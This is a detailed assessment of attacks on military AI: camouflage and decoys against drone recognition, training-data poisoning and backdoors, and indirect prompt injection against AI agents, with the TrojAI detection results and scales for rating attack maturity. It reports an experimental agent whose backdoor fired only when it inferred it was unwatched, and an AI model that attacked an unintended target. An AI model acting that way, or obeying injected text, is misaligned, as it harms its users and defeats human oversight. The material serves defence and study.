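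The evidence for the stripes' purpose comes from outside the Russian army. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, attributes the claim that they confuse AI to pro-Russian bloggers. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explained that they might do so because striped trucks look unlike anything in the model's training images. He also expected any one design to work only briefly, according to his Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), because Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes the same explanation from his interview with Radio Free Europe, so an assessor should count the explanation as one expert's view.

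None of these reports measures how often a Ukrainian model misses a striped truck. In RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an expert from the British defence institute says the stripes' effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Paint that changes only a truck's colour would not hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the drones remotely, and a pilot who can see the truck may not need the model to recognise it.

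### Decoys in Ukraine

Decoys have a better-documented effect, but mostly on people, radar and budgets. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed drones that Russia sends with its armed ones. A lens inside each gives it a radar echo similar to an armed drone's, and by press accounts they have made up about half of some attacks. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy therefore spends at least 50 times what the attacker spent on it.

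Ukraine responded in part with a cheaper weapon, the Sting interceptor drone, which costs about $2,500, roughly a quarter of the decoy's maximum price. A defender can therefore afford to shoot at doubtful targets without first working out which are real. Better recognition would still save interceptors, but the decoy has lost much of its economic advantage. A computed attack on a recognition model could lose its value in the same way, even if nobody fixes the model.

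Maurin served at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to promote them. He saw Russian soldiers respond to a fake radio call, but he is careful to describe the effect of deception on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a model trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

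Other reports have the same gap. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, describes dummy launchers placed in plain view near well-hidden real ones to mislead Ukrainian drone operators. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports mannequins in trenches and suggests that an AI system could mistake one for a soldier, but gives no observed case of this.

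Decoys may have to become more elaborate as recognition improves. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would reject it immediately. A convincing decoy would also have to imitate the aircraft's signals and the routine activity around it. That would make decoys more expensive and computed attacks relatively more attractive, though Chinese forces, among others, still train with decoys. Unlike a pattern computed for one model, an elaborate decoy can also deceive the analyst who checks the result.

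## Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and attacks on language models

Patches and decoys have to mislead a model that has already been trained. An attacker with access to the training data can instead build errors into the model in advance, and an attacker targeting a language model can send it hostile text. The importance of these attacks still depends on access, field conditions and advantage over simpler methods, but these factors apply differently than they do to patches. Poisoning requires much earlier access, often through a supplier, but distance and weather interfere less with its effect. Hostile text requires so little access that anyone able to send a message may be able to use it.

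### How a backdoor works

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a marking, called the trigger, to a small share of the training images and giving those images the wrong label. The model learns its normal task from the remaining images. In a well-known demonstration from 2017, a classifier misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. A buyer who tests the model only on ordinary images will not detect the backdoor.

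*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which altering 1% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor, and others that needed only 0.005%. Someone with access to the model file can plant one without altering any data, by changing the model's weights directly or building the backdoor into the network's design. The trigger can also be a photographic filter over the whole picture, or something that occurs naturally, such as a red car. With a naturally occurring trigger, the attacker changes only the images' labels.

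A backdoor avoids much of the digital-to-physical gap because the attacker chooses the trigger before training and can choose something coarse. A plain coloured panel 2 metres wide has no fine detail to lose, even when it is only about 36 pixels across in a drone's image. But a coarse trigger risks exposing the backdoor, because similar shapes appear by chance, and somebody will eventually become suspicious if the detector misses every vehicle parked beside a blue tarpaulin.

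The attacker's access is harder to judge. The attacker has to influence the model's training, perhaps years before the mission, but does not need a copy of the finished model. The attack then depends on that model being installed on the enemy's aircraft and staying there.

A backdoor could hide every vehicle with the right marking from every copy of the model, whereas a camouflage net hides only one vehicle. But it is fairer to compare a backdoor with ordinary sabotage, since a person who can tamper with a training set can often steal or delete it too. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* argues that an ordinary cyberattack is often more practical for anyone already inside the network. However, a spy who expects to lose that access before a war has good reason to prefer a backdoor, because it stays in the model after the spy has gone.

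### Where a military supply chain is exposed

Defence developers usually build on existing datasets and models, each of which gives attackers a possible way in. Some large public datasets are spread across many web servers, and security researchers warned in 2023 that an outsider who took over an expired domain name could alter part of a dataset that developers still trusted. A ministry's own radar images of enemy launchers do not come from the web, so specialised detectors are less exposed to this attack. But developers often adapt a model that someone else pretrained on public data, and the 2017 demonstration showed that a backdoor can survive the adaptation.

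Pretrained models can also carry ordinary malware. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and others were still appearing a year later. Like other known attacks through pretrained models so far, these files ran ordinary malicious code on the computer that opened them and had no hidden triggers.

Contractors' staff collect, label and prepare data, so they already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. Public details are scarce, but the case suggests that even a junior insider could do serious damage.

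Developers shrink a model before loading it onto a drone's small computer. Academic researchers have built backdoors that shrinking the model activates, so a test of the full-size model would miss them. Testers therefore need to examine the version that runs on the drone.

Retraining models in the field gives the enemy another way to corrupt them, because the enemy controls what many of the training images show. Ukraine can retrain its models on photographs of striped Russian trucks, but Russia chooses which trucks to paint. Hypothetically, if Russia painted stripes only on decoys for a few months, a model might learn to dismiss all striped vehicles as decoys, including a real launcher. Russia would not need access to Ukraine's systems, but the attack would depend on how Ukraine labelled its images.

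The usual precautions deal with only part of this. A digital signature proves that a model file has not changed since someone signed it, which guards against tampering in transit, but it cannot show that the training data was clean.

### TrojAI's search for backdoors in finished models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in February 2019 to help buyers detect backdoors in models from outside suppliers. Work began in 2020. IARPA assumed that the buyer can see little or nothing of how a model was trained and must decide from the model alone whether it contains a backdoor. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors without ruining the model.

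Teams from universities and companies wrote programs that examined a model and returned the probability that it had a backdoor. NIST kept the test models secret and ran the programs on NIST's own computers, with no internet connection, so that nobody could study the models by hand or tune a program to them directly. Outside researchers could also enter. Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from models with a few simple layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

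The testers also had to take care over the clean models, because a badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that look like a backdoor, and an ordinary evasion attack can imitate one. So they required high accuracy and made the models as resistant to evasion as they reasonably could.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large networks, where the traces of a backdoor are fainter. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor if there were one. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful.

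The table gives the best trigger-inversion result for each of ten of the rounds. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1.

| What the tested models did | Round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classified images | February 2021 | 0.93 |
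| Judged whether a text was positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answered questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Detected objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classified street signs | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detected objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Steered a simulated agent | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Recognised hackers' control traffic on a network | February 2024 | 0.71 |
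| Generated text (language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but they overstate how useful detection would be to a buyer, because backdoors were far more common in the tests than they are likely to be in practice. Suppose a program catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If a ministry screens 1,000 models and only one has a backdoor, the program will raise about 100 alarms, of which at most one is correct. The ministry then has to investigate every flagged model or discard many sound ones.

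The teams also had many examples to learn from, including 1,000 models in the first round that the testers had marked as clean or backdoored. Programs that did well in one round often did worse on models from another, and small changes in how a model had been trained could make them less accurate. Several teams adapted their methods to work with few examples, but a buyer with one unfamiliar model still has a harder task than the contestants did.

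### Weak backdoors, accidental ones and removal

The perfect score on language models came from only 12 test models. Their backdoors were also strong, because the testers included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later tried the four perfect-scoring programs on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst program did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, weak backdoors had made much less difference, typically lowering scores by less than 0.05.

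A weak backdoor would not suit a launcher crew, who need it to work the first time. It could be useful to a saboteur who can send as many messages as necessary and only wants an enemy's message-reading system to fail occasionally.

Some models have weaknesses that nobody planted. If nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows. Such accidental triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI. Whether a weakness was planted may not matter much to a defender, who needs to fix any fault an enemy can exploit, but it matters a great deal to an investigator deciding whether a supplier is working for a foreign intelligence service.

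Once a program has found a backdoor, the owner will usually want to repair the model, because a large one is expensive to replace. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

For a model that never had a backdoor, the first fraction counts as 1, so the score measures only the damage done by the treatment. In a 2024 round on image classifiers, a simple method that deletes some of the weights left the trigger working 24% of the time. It also reduced the accuracy of healthy models to 51%, a large loss for a treatment used as a precaution. A method from the research institute SRI, which corrects the model's internal signals as it runs, left the trigger working 7% of the time and healthy models at 98% accuracy. SRI had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, so the result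 may not carry over to a new kind of model. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of backdoors remains an unsolved problem.

Their researchers also ran the detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the methods can miss weak backdoors, and a state that had planted a backdoor for wartime would have no reason to use it yet.

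The report calls large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect scores in the April 2024 round, because that test was easy compared with what may come. Its triggers and responses were fixed sentences, but the trigger in a current model could be a topic or a turn in the conversation, and there are far too many of those to search.

### How few documents can poison a language model

A language model learns from more text than anyone can check, so the risk of poisoning depends heavily on how much of that text an attacker would have to write. Researchers had usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training text, and one earlier experiment poisoned 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

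Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, so their percentage of the training data is the wrong measure. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

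The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers measured the effect by how much more unpredictable the output became after the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant noticeably broken text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 points.

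The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The backdoor made Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This result may be more relevant to a defence ministry, which is more likely to commission fine-tuning than to train a large model from scratch. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them, though nobody has studied closely how practical that would be.

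The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor in fairly small models. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and earlier studies of this are inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain circumstances, might need more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents past any filters the developer uses.

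A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could be useful to an enemy if the model translates or summarises intercepted messages. The enemy writes those messages, so it can put the trigger phrase in any of them. The gibberish would be easy to notice, though, and an analyst could turn to the original message.

### Hostile instructions in ordinary text

An attacker can also manipulate a language model without tampering with its training. The model receives both the user's instructions and the material to work on as text, so it can process a sentence in the material as an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker deliberately inserts such a sentence. The injection is indirect when the sentence is in something the system reads for the user, such as an e-mail, a web page or a document.

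Attackers can easily reach these systems because the systems are built to process other people's writing. An intelligence service takes in its enemy's messages, web posts and captured papers every day, and may copy them onto closed networks that outsiders could not easily enter. The attacker needs neither the model's weights nor a substitute model. Field conditions hardly matter either, because the text usually arrives exactly as written. Scanning or transcription might garble it, but the attacker does not have to allow for printing, camera angle or weather.

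The enemy cannot see the system's replies, and may not know which model reads the captured papers, what instructions that model has, or whether the last attempt worked.

The advantage of a hidden instruction over older methods depends on what the system can do. Armies have long planted false documents, and a good forgery deceives the analyst as well as the machine. A hidden instruction can also change how the system handles other material, for example by making it omit a genuine report from a summary. If the system can send messages, it might leak what it has read. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that could have leaked data through documents it consulted. A closed network may offer no way to send data out, so the bigger worry there is an omission, which an analyst who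 reads only the summary would not notice.

### How often injection works

The largest body of evidence comes from a three-week public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and controlling a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did the harmful thing and then concealed this in its answer. In one, the attacker had to make an e-mail assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

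Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The contestants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the response and try again. An enemy would not have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

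A low rate per attempt offers limited protection when attempts cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs eight attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and at 0.5% the attacker needs 139. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide. But successes in the competition kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that the contestants were not running out of ideas.

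Those models date from late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers reran the competition several times up to August 2026, and a bug bounty now pays people to attack agents in the form customers use. For a more recent model, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the figure that OpenAI published in October, which implies that about one attack in 35 got through. OpenAI used its own test, so the figure is not directly comparable with the competition's results.

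*INFUSE* (2026), a set of standard tests that also appeared in October, produced much higher rates. According to an AI judge, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, and a stricter automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. These are averages across systems with no added defences, including older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so they are a better guide to an agent that a unit builds cheaply than to the best commercial agents. The hostile text also interfered with ordinary work. By the AI judge's count, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack.

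Developers can train a model to resist injection and add filters or monitors, but attackers who adapt to these defences still get past them. A full record of the agent's actions helps investigators afterwards, but it is often too long for anyone to check while the agent works. It is safer to assume that some hostile text will succeed and to restrict what the agent can do next. An agent that can only draft a summary for a person to check against the originals does far less harm when it goes wrong than one that can delete files.

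### Military agents as targets

Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to start building AI agents for the Army's own networks. The task force trains agents in an isolated environment, then lets them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network while people check the results. By October it had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none of its agents "have strayed to this point". Each agent starts with narrow permissions, which the command widens as the agent learns.

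Eubank was describing agents working under supervision, and his statement does not show how they would behave if somebody tried to mislead them. Past good behaviour is also weak grounds for widening an agent's permissions, because an agent with a backdoor behaves well until it meets the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent whose backdoor activated only when the agent inferred that nobody was watching. They also warn that a compromised agent can pass hostile instructions to others in its team.

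A second Army project, Griffin, is meant to produce agents that read the service's many network sensors and respond to intruders automatically, at first alongside a human operator. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, asked industry to help secure the agents. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). Sok called an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended the attack.

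His concern is reasonable, because network records can contain text that an intruder chose, such as a file name. A misled agent might ignore a compromised computer or cut off a healthy one. The Army's requirements include a complete record of every action, adjustable confidence thresholds for taking action, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo commands. These would limit the damage from many errors that somebody notices. An undo command can reconnect a computer but cannot retrieve leaked data or recover the hours in which an agent overlooked an intruder.

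The Pentagon is also using language models more widely in its ordinary work. In late August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and cleared both for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026), a critical opinion article. Other tools are closer to combat. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Speed increases the risk from injection because a commander who gets new options within seconds may not have time to look up the documents behind them.

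*AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports the view of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that developers must protect their models from misuse. Developers can make a difference, since the most resistant model in the competition failed about one-seventeenth as often as the least resistant. But the armed force using a model decides what material it processes and what actions it may take.

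Agents that attack may be the most exposed to prompt injection. Army Cyber Command is developing a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an opponent's systems and "neutralize" targets there, according to documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). The opponent would control much of what the agents read there and could plant misleading text. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a task is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked unintended targets. Krueger was talking about systems that go wrong by themselves, but an enemy could use prompt injection to cause the same kind of failure deliberately.

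## Scales for rating how mature an attack is

An adversarial patch, a backdoor and a hostile instruction need very different evidence, so an assessor ranking them needs a common scale. Technology readiness levels record how far testing has gone. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, records whether anyone has used a technique outside research. FRAME, an academic method, estimates the risk to a particular system. An assessor can apply all three using only published results.

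### Readiness levels for a patch

NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) to measure the maturity of new technology. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on rating AI systems automatically, describes nine levels that run from observing basic principles to proving a system in its operational environment. The Pentagon has long used them to judge equipment it is developing. The table applies them to an attack that uses a patch meant to hide a vehicle from an aerial detector. A "relevant" environment resembles the real setting in the ways that matter, while an "operational" environment is the real setting.

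| Level | Requirement | Public evidence for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principle observed | Small computed changes make image classifiers fail |
| 2 | Application proposed | Researchers propose hiding vehicles and aircraft from overhead cameras |
| 3 | Concept proved by experiment | Patches added to image files defeat detectors |
| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | Weak: Shrestha and colleagues had no successes on model vehicles within their simulated range |
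| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | Partial: Du and colleagues' printed patches lowered detection scores for real cars |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | None: RAND's printed patches did not hide a Jeep |
| 7 | Prototype works in an operational environment | None |
| 8 | Finished system passes its tests | None |
| 9 | System proven in real operations | None |

The teams used different patches against different detectors, so their results do not show one attack moving up the scale, and a level applies to one version of the attack rather than to patches in general. The Australian patch reached roughly level 5, but a practical problem kept it from level 6. Woo and Lee describe tests in sun and shade, on parked and moving cars, but the patches were printed on coated paper of 160 grams per square metre, about twice the weight of office paper, which would not last long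 on an army truck in the rain.

Publishing more papers does not in itself raise an attack's maturity level. Shrestha and colleagues cite at least eleven earlier studies of attacks on aerial or satellite images, and only three mention the physical world in their titles, though titles are a rough guide. Another ten experiments on image files would only strengthen the case for a level 3 rating.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 proposal for adapting the scale, adds the useful rule that a system's level is that of its least mature part. To hide a truck, a force needs a pattern, a durable sheet to print it on, knowledge of the enemy's detector, and a way to tell when the pattern has stopped working. If the pattern is at level 5 but the plan for identifying the detector is only an idea, the whole capability is at level 2.

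### A level holds against one target

NASA's scale does not specify a target because it was designed for technology such as rocket engines, which do not have one. A patch at level 5 against one detector may be at level 3 against another, and it can lose its rating when a detector is retrained, even if the patch stays the same. The reflectors in RAND's radar test could have been rated mature against the original detector, but that rating would not have applied after the detector was retrained.

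A rating is useful only if it includes the target, the version and the date. According to *RAIL*, the machine-learning adaptation of the scale has "switchbacks", which let a project return to an earlier level. Attack ratings need the same provision, and perhaps an expiry date.

A level based on public evidence gives a defender only a minimum, because an opponent may have gone further in secret. A low level also does not mean the defender has a long time to prepare. An aircraft at level 5 may be a decade from service, but a force that already has a good copy of the enemy's detector could print a patch and try it in an exercise within weeks.

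### The case for a different readiness test

A US Air Force test pilot and an academic at the National Intelligence University argue that the scale also misjudges the AI under attack. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach level 7, with a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their example is a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against adversarial camouflage. They argue that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so a successful demonstration is better evidence of future performance for a machine than for a model.

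They propose keeping staged levels but adding five criteria, each with a minimum standard that the system must meet before deployment:

- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement;
- justified confidence, based on tests across many conditions, including deliberate attempts to break the system;
- governance, which covers oversight, records of changes, monitoring and a way to switch the system off;
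- data readiness, or whether the training and test data cover the conditions of the mission;
- human readiness, or whether operators know when to trust the system and when to doubt it.

Governance matters most for dealing with ratings that expire. Browne and Bailey warn that a system can be ready when it enters service and become "un-ready" after someone retrains it on new data. For example, a fix for one adversarial patch could make a detector worse at finding trucks without patches, so a defender should repeat its tests after every fix.

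A level on the old scale records only that a demonstration succeeded, not how many conditions it covered. Lenient testing could also be blamed, since a brittle model would not reach level 7 if an "operational environment" had to include fog, unfamiliar terrain and an opponent who adapts. But a programme under pressure to deliver has good reason to test in clear weather. Browne and Bailey similarly want an independent team to make the assessment, to counter developers' optimism.

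Their paper does not apply the five criteria to a real system, and they acknowledge that some are hard to measure. Deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement, ratings of human readiness can be subjective, and governance can turn into box-ticking. *RAIL* provides some other evidence that the choice of scale matters. It describes related work in which defence experts called TRLs ineffective for AI, and in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale. The two scales can therefore give very different ratings, but only the systems' later performance could show which was the better guide.

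Much of the framework can also serve as a checklist for the attacker. Data readiness then means whether the attacker has pictures from the enemy's sensor, and human readiness means whether the truck's crew know which drones the patch is meant to fool.

### MITRE ATLAS and its three grades

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, built its catalogue of attacks on AI with Microsoft and other contributors. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* dates the first version, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, to October 2020. The matrix followed the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, so that security analysts could fit attacks on AI into a scheme they already used. MITRE (2021) relaunched it as ATLAS the following June, with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE counts 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, a training company,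 gives 170, presumably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

Until late 2025, someone reading the catalogue could not easily tell a laboratory result from a method that criminals were using. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique, based on the evidence for its use:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
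- **Realized:** a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that visitors to the website can now filter the catalogue by grade. MITRE's published totals do not divide the techniques by grade, but the data file behind the website, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, gives the grade of each technique. In a late 2025 version, looking up a victim's research in journals and conference proceedings was graded "feasible", searching for published weaknesses in common AI models "demonstrated", and scanning a victim's systems for AI tools "realized".

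The same file grades searching preprint servers as "demonstrated", one step above searching journals, although reading a journal is no harder or less proven than reading a preprint. The grades differ because MITRE has a suitable example of one and not of the other, so a low grade may mean only that nobody has reported a case. This is a serious limitation for military use, because successful concealment rarely becomes public.

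A vehicle-hiding patch falls under "physical countermeasures", a sub-technique that MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures* defines as covering patterns on stickers and T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and tools for disrupting sensors, such as laser pointers. PromptRiskDB's *Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the entry on another site, gives the grade as "demonstrated" and lists one case study, from 2020, in which MITRE's red team made a commercial face-identification service misidentify someone. The team also found valid accounts and ran code through the service's interface. The exercise shows that physical attacks can work against a product in use, but it is no evidence about a patch on a truck seen from a drone, so an assessor who took the grade from the entry would be applying a result about faces to vehicles.

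The list of contributors helps explain why military sensors get so little attention. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for the latest phase, five are banks and only one, Booz Allen Hamilton, is mainly a government and defence contractor. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents, so ATLAS is likely to be more useful to an army for protecting AI office assistants than for protecting targeting systems.

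### How FRAME calculates a risk score

ATLAS gives a technique the same grade whatever the target, but *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is meant to rank the attacks that one kind of attacker could make on one system. Its developers, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, designed it for owners who know their system well but know little about adversarial machine learning.

The owner first fills in a questionnaire about the system, what the chosen attacker can reach, and how much harm different failures would do. For each attack on a fixed list, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the conditions that the attack needs, so one very unlikely condition pulls the whole result down. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published papers. If F is the feasibility, R the published success rate and H the harm, each from 0 to 1, with subscripts for digital and physical versions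 of the attack, then:

likelihood = 1 − (1 − F_digital × R_digital) × (1 − F_physical × R_physical)

risk = 10 × likelihood × H

Suppose the enemy cannot enter the network and can only use a physical patch, with a feasibility of 0.6 and a harm of 0.8. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a patch succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres and 4% of the time from 50–63 metres. The first rate gives a risk of 10 × 0.6 × 0.69 × 0.8 = 3.3, and the second gives 0.2. The same patch could therefore rank near the top or bottom of the list, depending on which result FRAME retrieves.

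FRAME takes its success rates from a data set that ChatGPT-4o extracted from papers in leading journals and conferences. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Where no paper matches the system exactly, FRAME averages looser matches and gives them less weight, so the score for a military detector might be based partly on experiments with road signs. The scores also reflect researchers' preference for publishing successes.

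To calculate feasibility scores, FRAME multiplies the conditions, converts the results to a logarithmic scale, and rescales them so that the easiest attack on the list scores 1 and the hardest scores 0. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks. An attack that scores 1 is therefore the easiest of its type on the list, but may still be very hard. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an organisation with several models merge the separate rankings into one, but under this formula equal scores from two systems need not mean equal risk.

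### What the experts judged

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, none of them military. The systems' tasks were ranking an online shop's customer reviews, classifying e-mail malware, steering traffic in a mobile network, ranking the quality of images, directing a communications satellite's beams and judging the relevance of products. The systems' owners generally agreed with FRAME's rankings. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning gave its overall accuracy an average rating of 9 out of 10.

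That is encouraging, but the specialists worked as a group and saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it. Agreeing with a plausible list is much easier than producing the same one independently. Nobody attacked the six systems to test whether the top-ranked attacks worked best, so the 9 out of 10 measures how reasonable the output looked to the specialists.

The online shop example also shows how a score can become outdated. The greatest risk, scoring 5.984, was that someone would submit many versions of a review and watch which ones ranked highly. Published studies suggested that retraining the model on such attacks would cut their success rate to 30% of its earlier level, which lowered the score to 1.795. An attack that slows the system down, scoring 2.849, then became the greatest risk. FRAME thus handles retraining more explicitly than TRLs or ATLAS do, but the 30% figure came from other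 models, and the shop's might have responded differently.

### Three ratings of the same patch

| Method | What it rates | Result for a vehicle-hiding patch |
|---|---|---|
| TRLs | How far testing of one version has gone | About 5 for the best printed pattern, and perhaps 2 for the whole capability |
| MITRE ATLAS | The best documented evidence for a broad technique | "Demonstrated", from an exercise on face identification |
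| FRAME | The risk to one system from one attacker | 0.2 to 3.3 in the example above, depending on viewing height |

Level 5 and "demonstrated" come from unrelated tests, so an assessor who treated their similarity as agreement between two methods would mislead the reader. FRAME's wide range is more informative because it identifies a fact that would change the decision.

None of the three methods compares attacks with older techniques, either. A patch could reach level 9 and still hide trucks less well than a camouflage net. FRAME cannot measure this because its list contains only attacks on machine learning.

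### Guesses about the enemy

Critics object that numerical ratings make guesswork look like measurement. FRAME reports risks to three decimal places, although the owner rates each harm by ticking one of five boxes from "very low" to "very high". The shop knew how customers submit reviews because it runs the website, but a defence ministry has to guess what a foreign intelligence service has stolen. Small differences between assessors' guesses also grow when the scores are multiplied. If one assessor gives each of four conditions 0.5 and another gives each 0.75, the second assessor's product is about five times the first's, though the logarithmic scale later narrows the gap. TRLs and ATLAS need fewer such guesses only because they leave the enemy's access out of the rating.

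Assessors guess anyway, and a questionnaire at least makes them write the guesses down. Two officers who call a patch "a serious threat" and "a laboratory curiosity" may argue without finding out where they differ. If both have scored the enemy's access to the detector, they can see whether they disagree about that, and they can change the score when a captured drone provides better evidence. Written questions also make omissions easier to find. In FRAME's trial, the specialists noticed that the questionnaire had no question about how many queries an attack needs, although a monitored system might detect a large number, and they suggested adding one.

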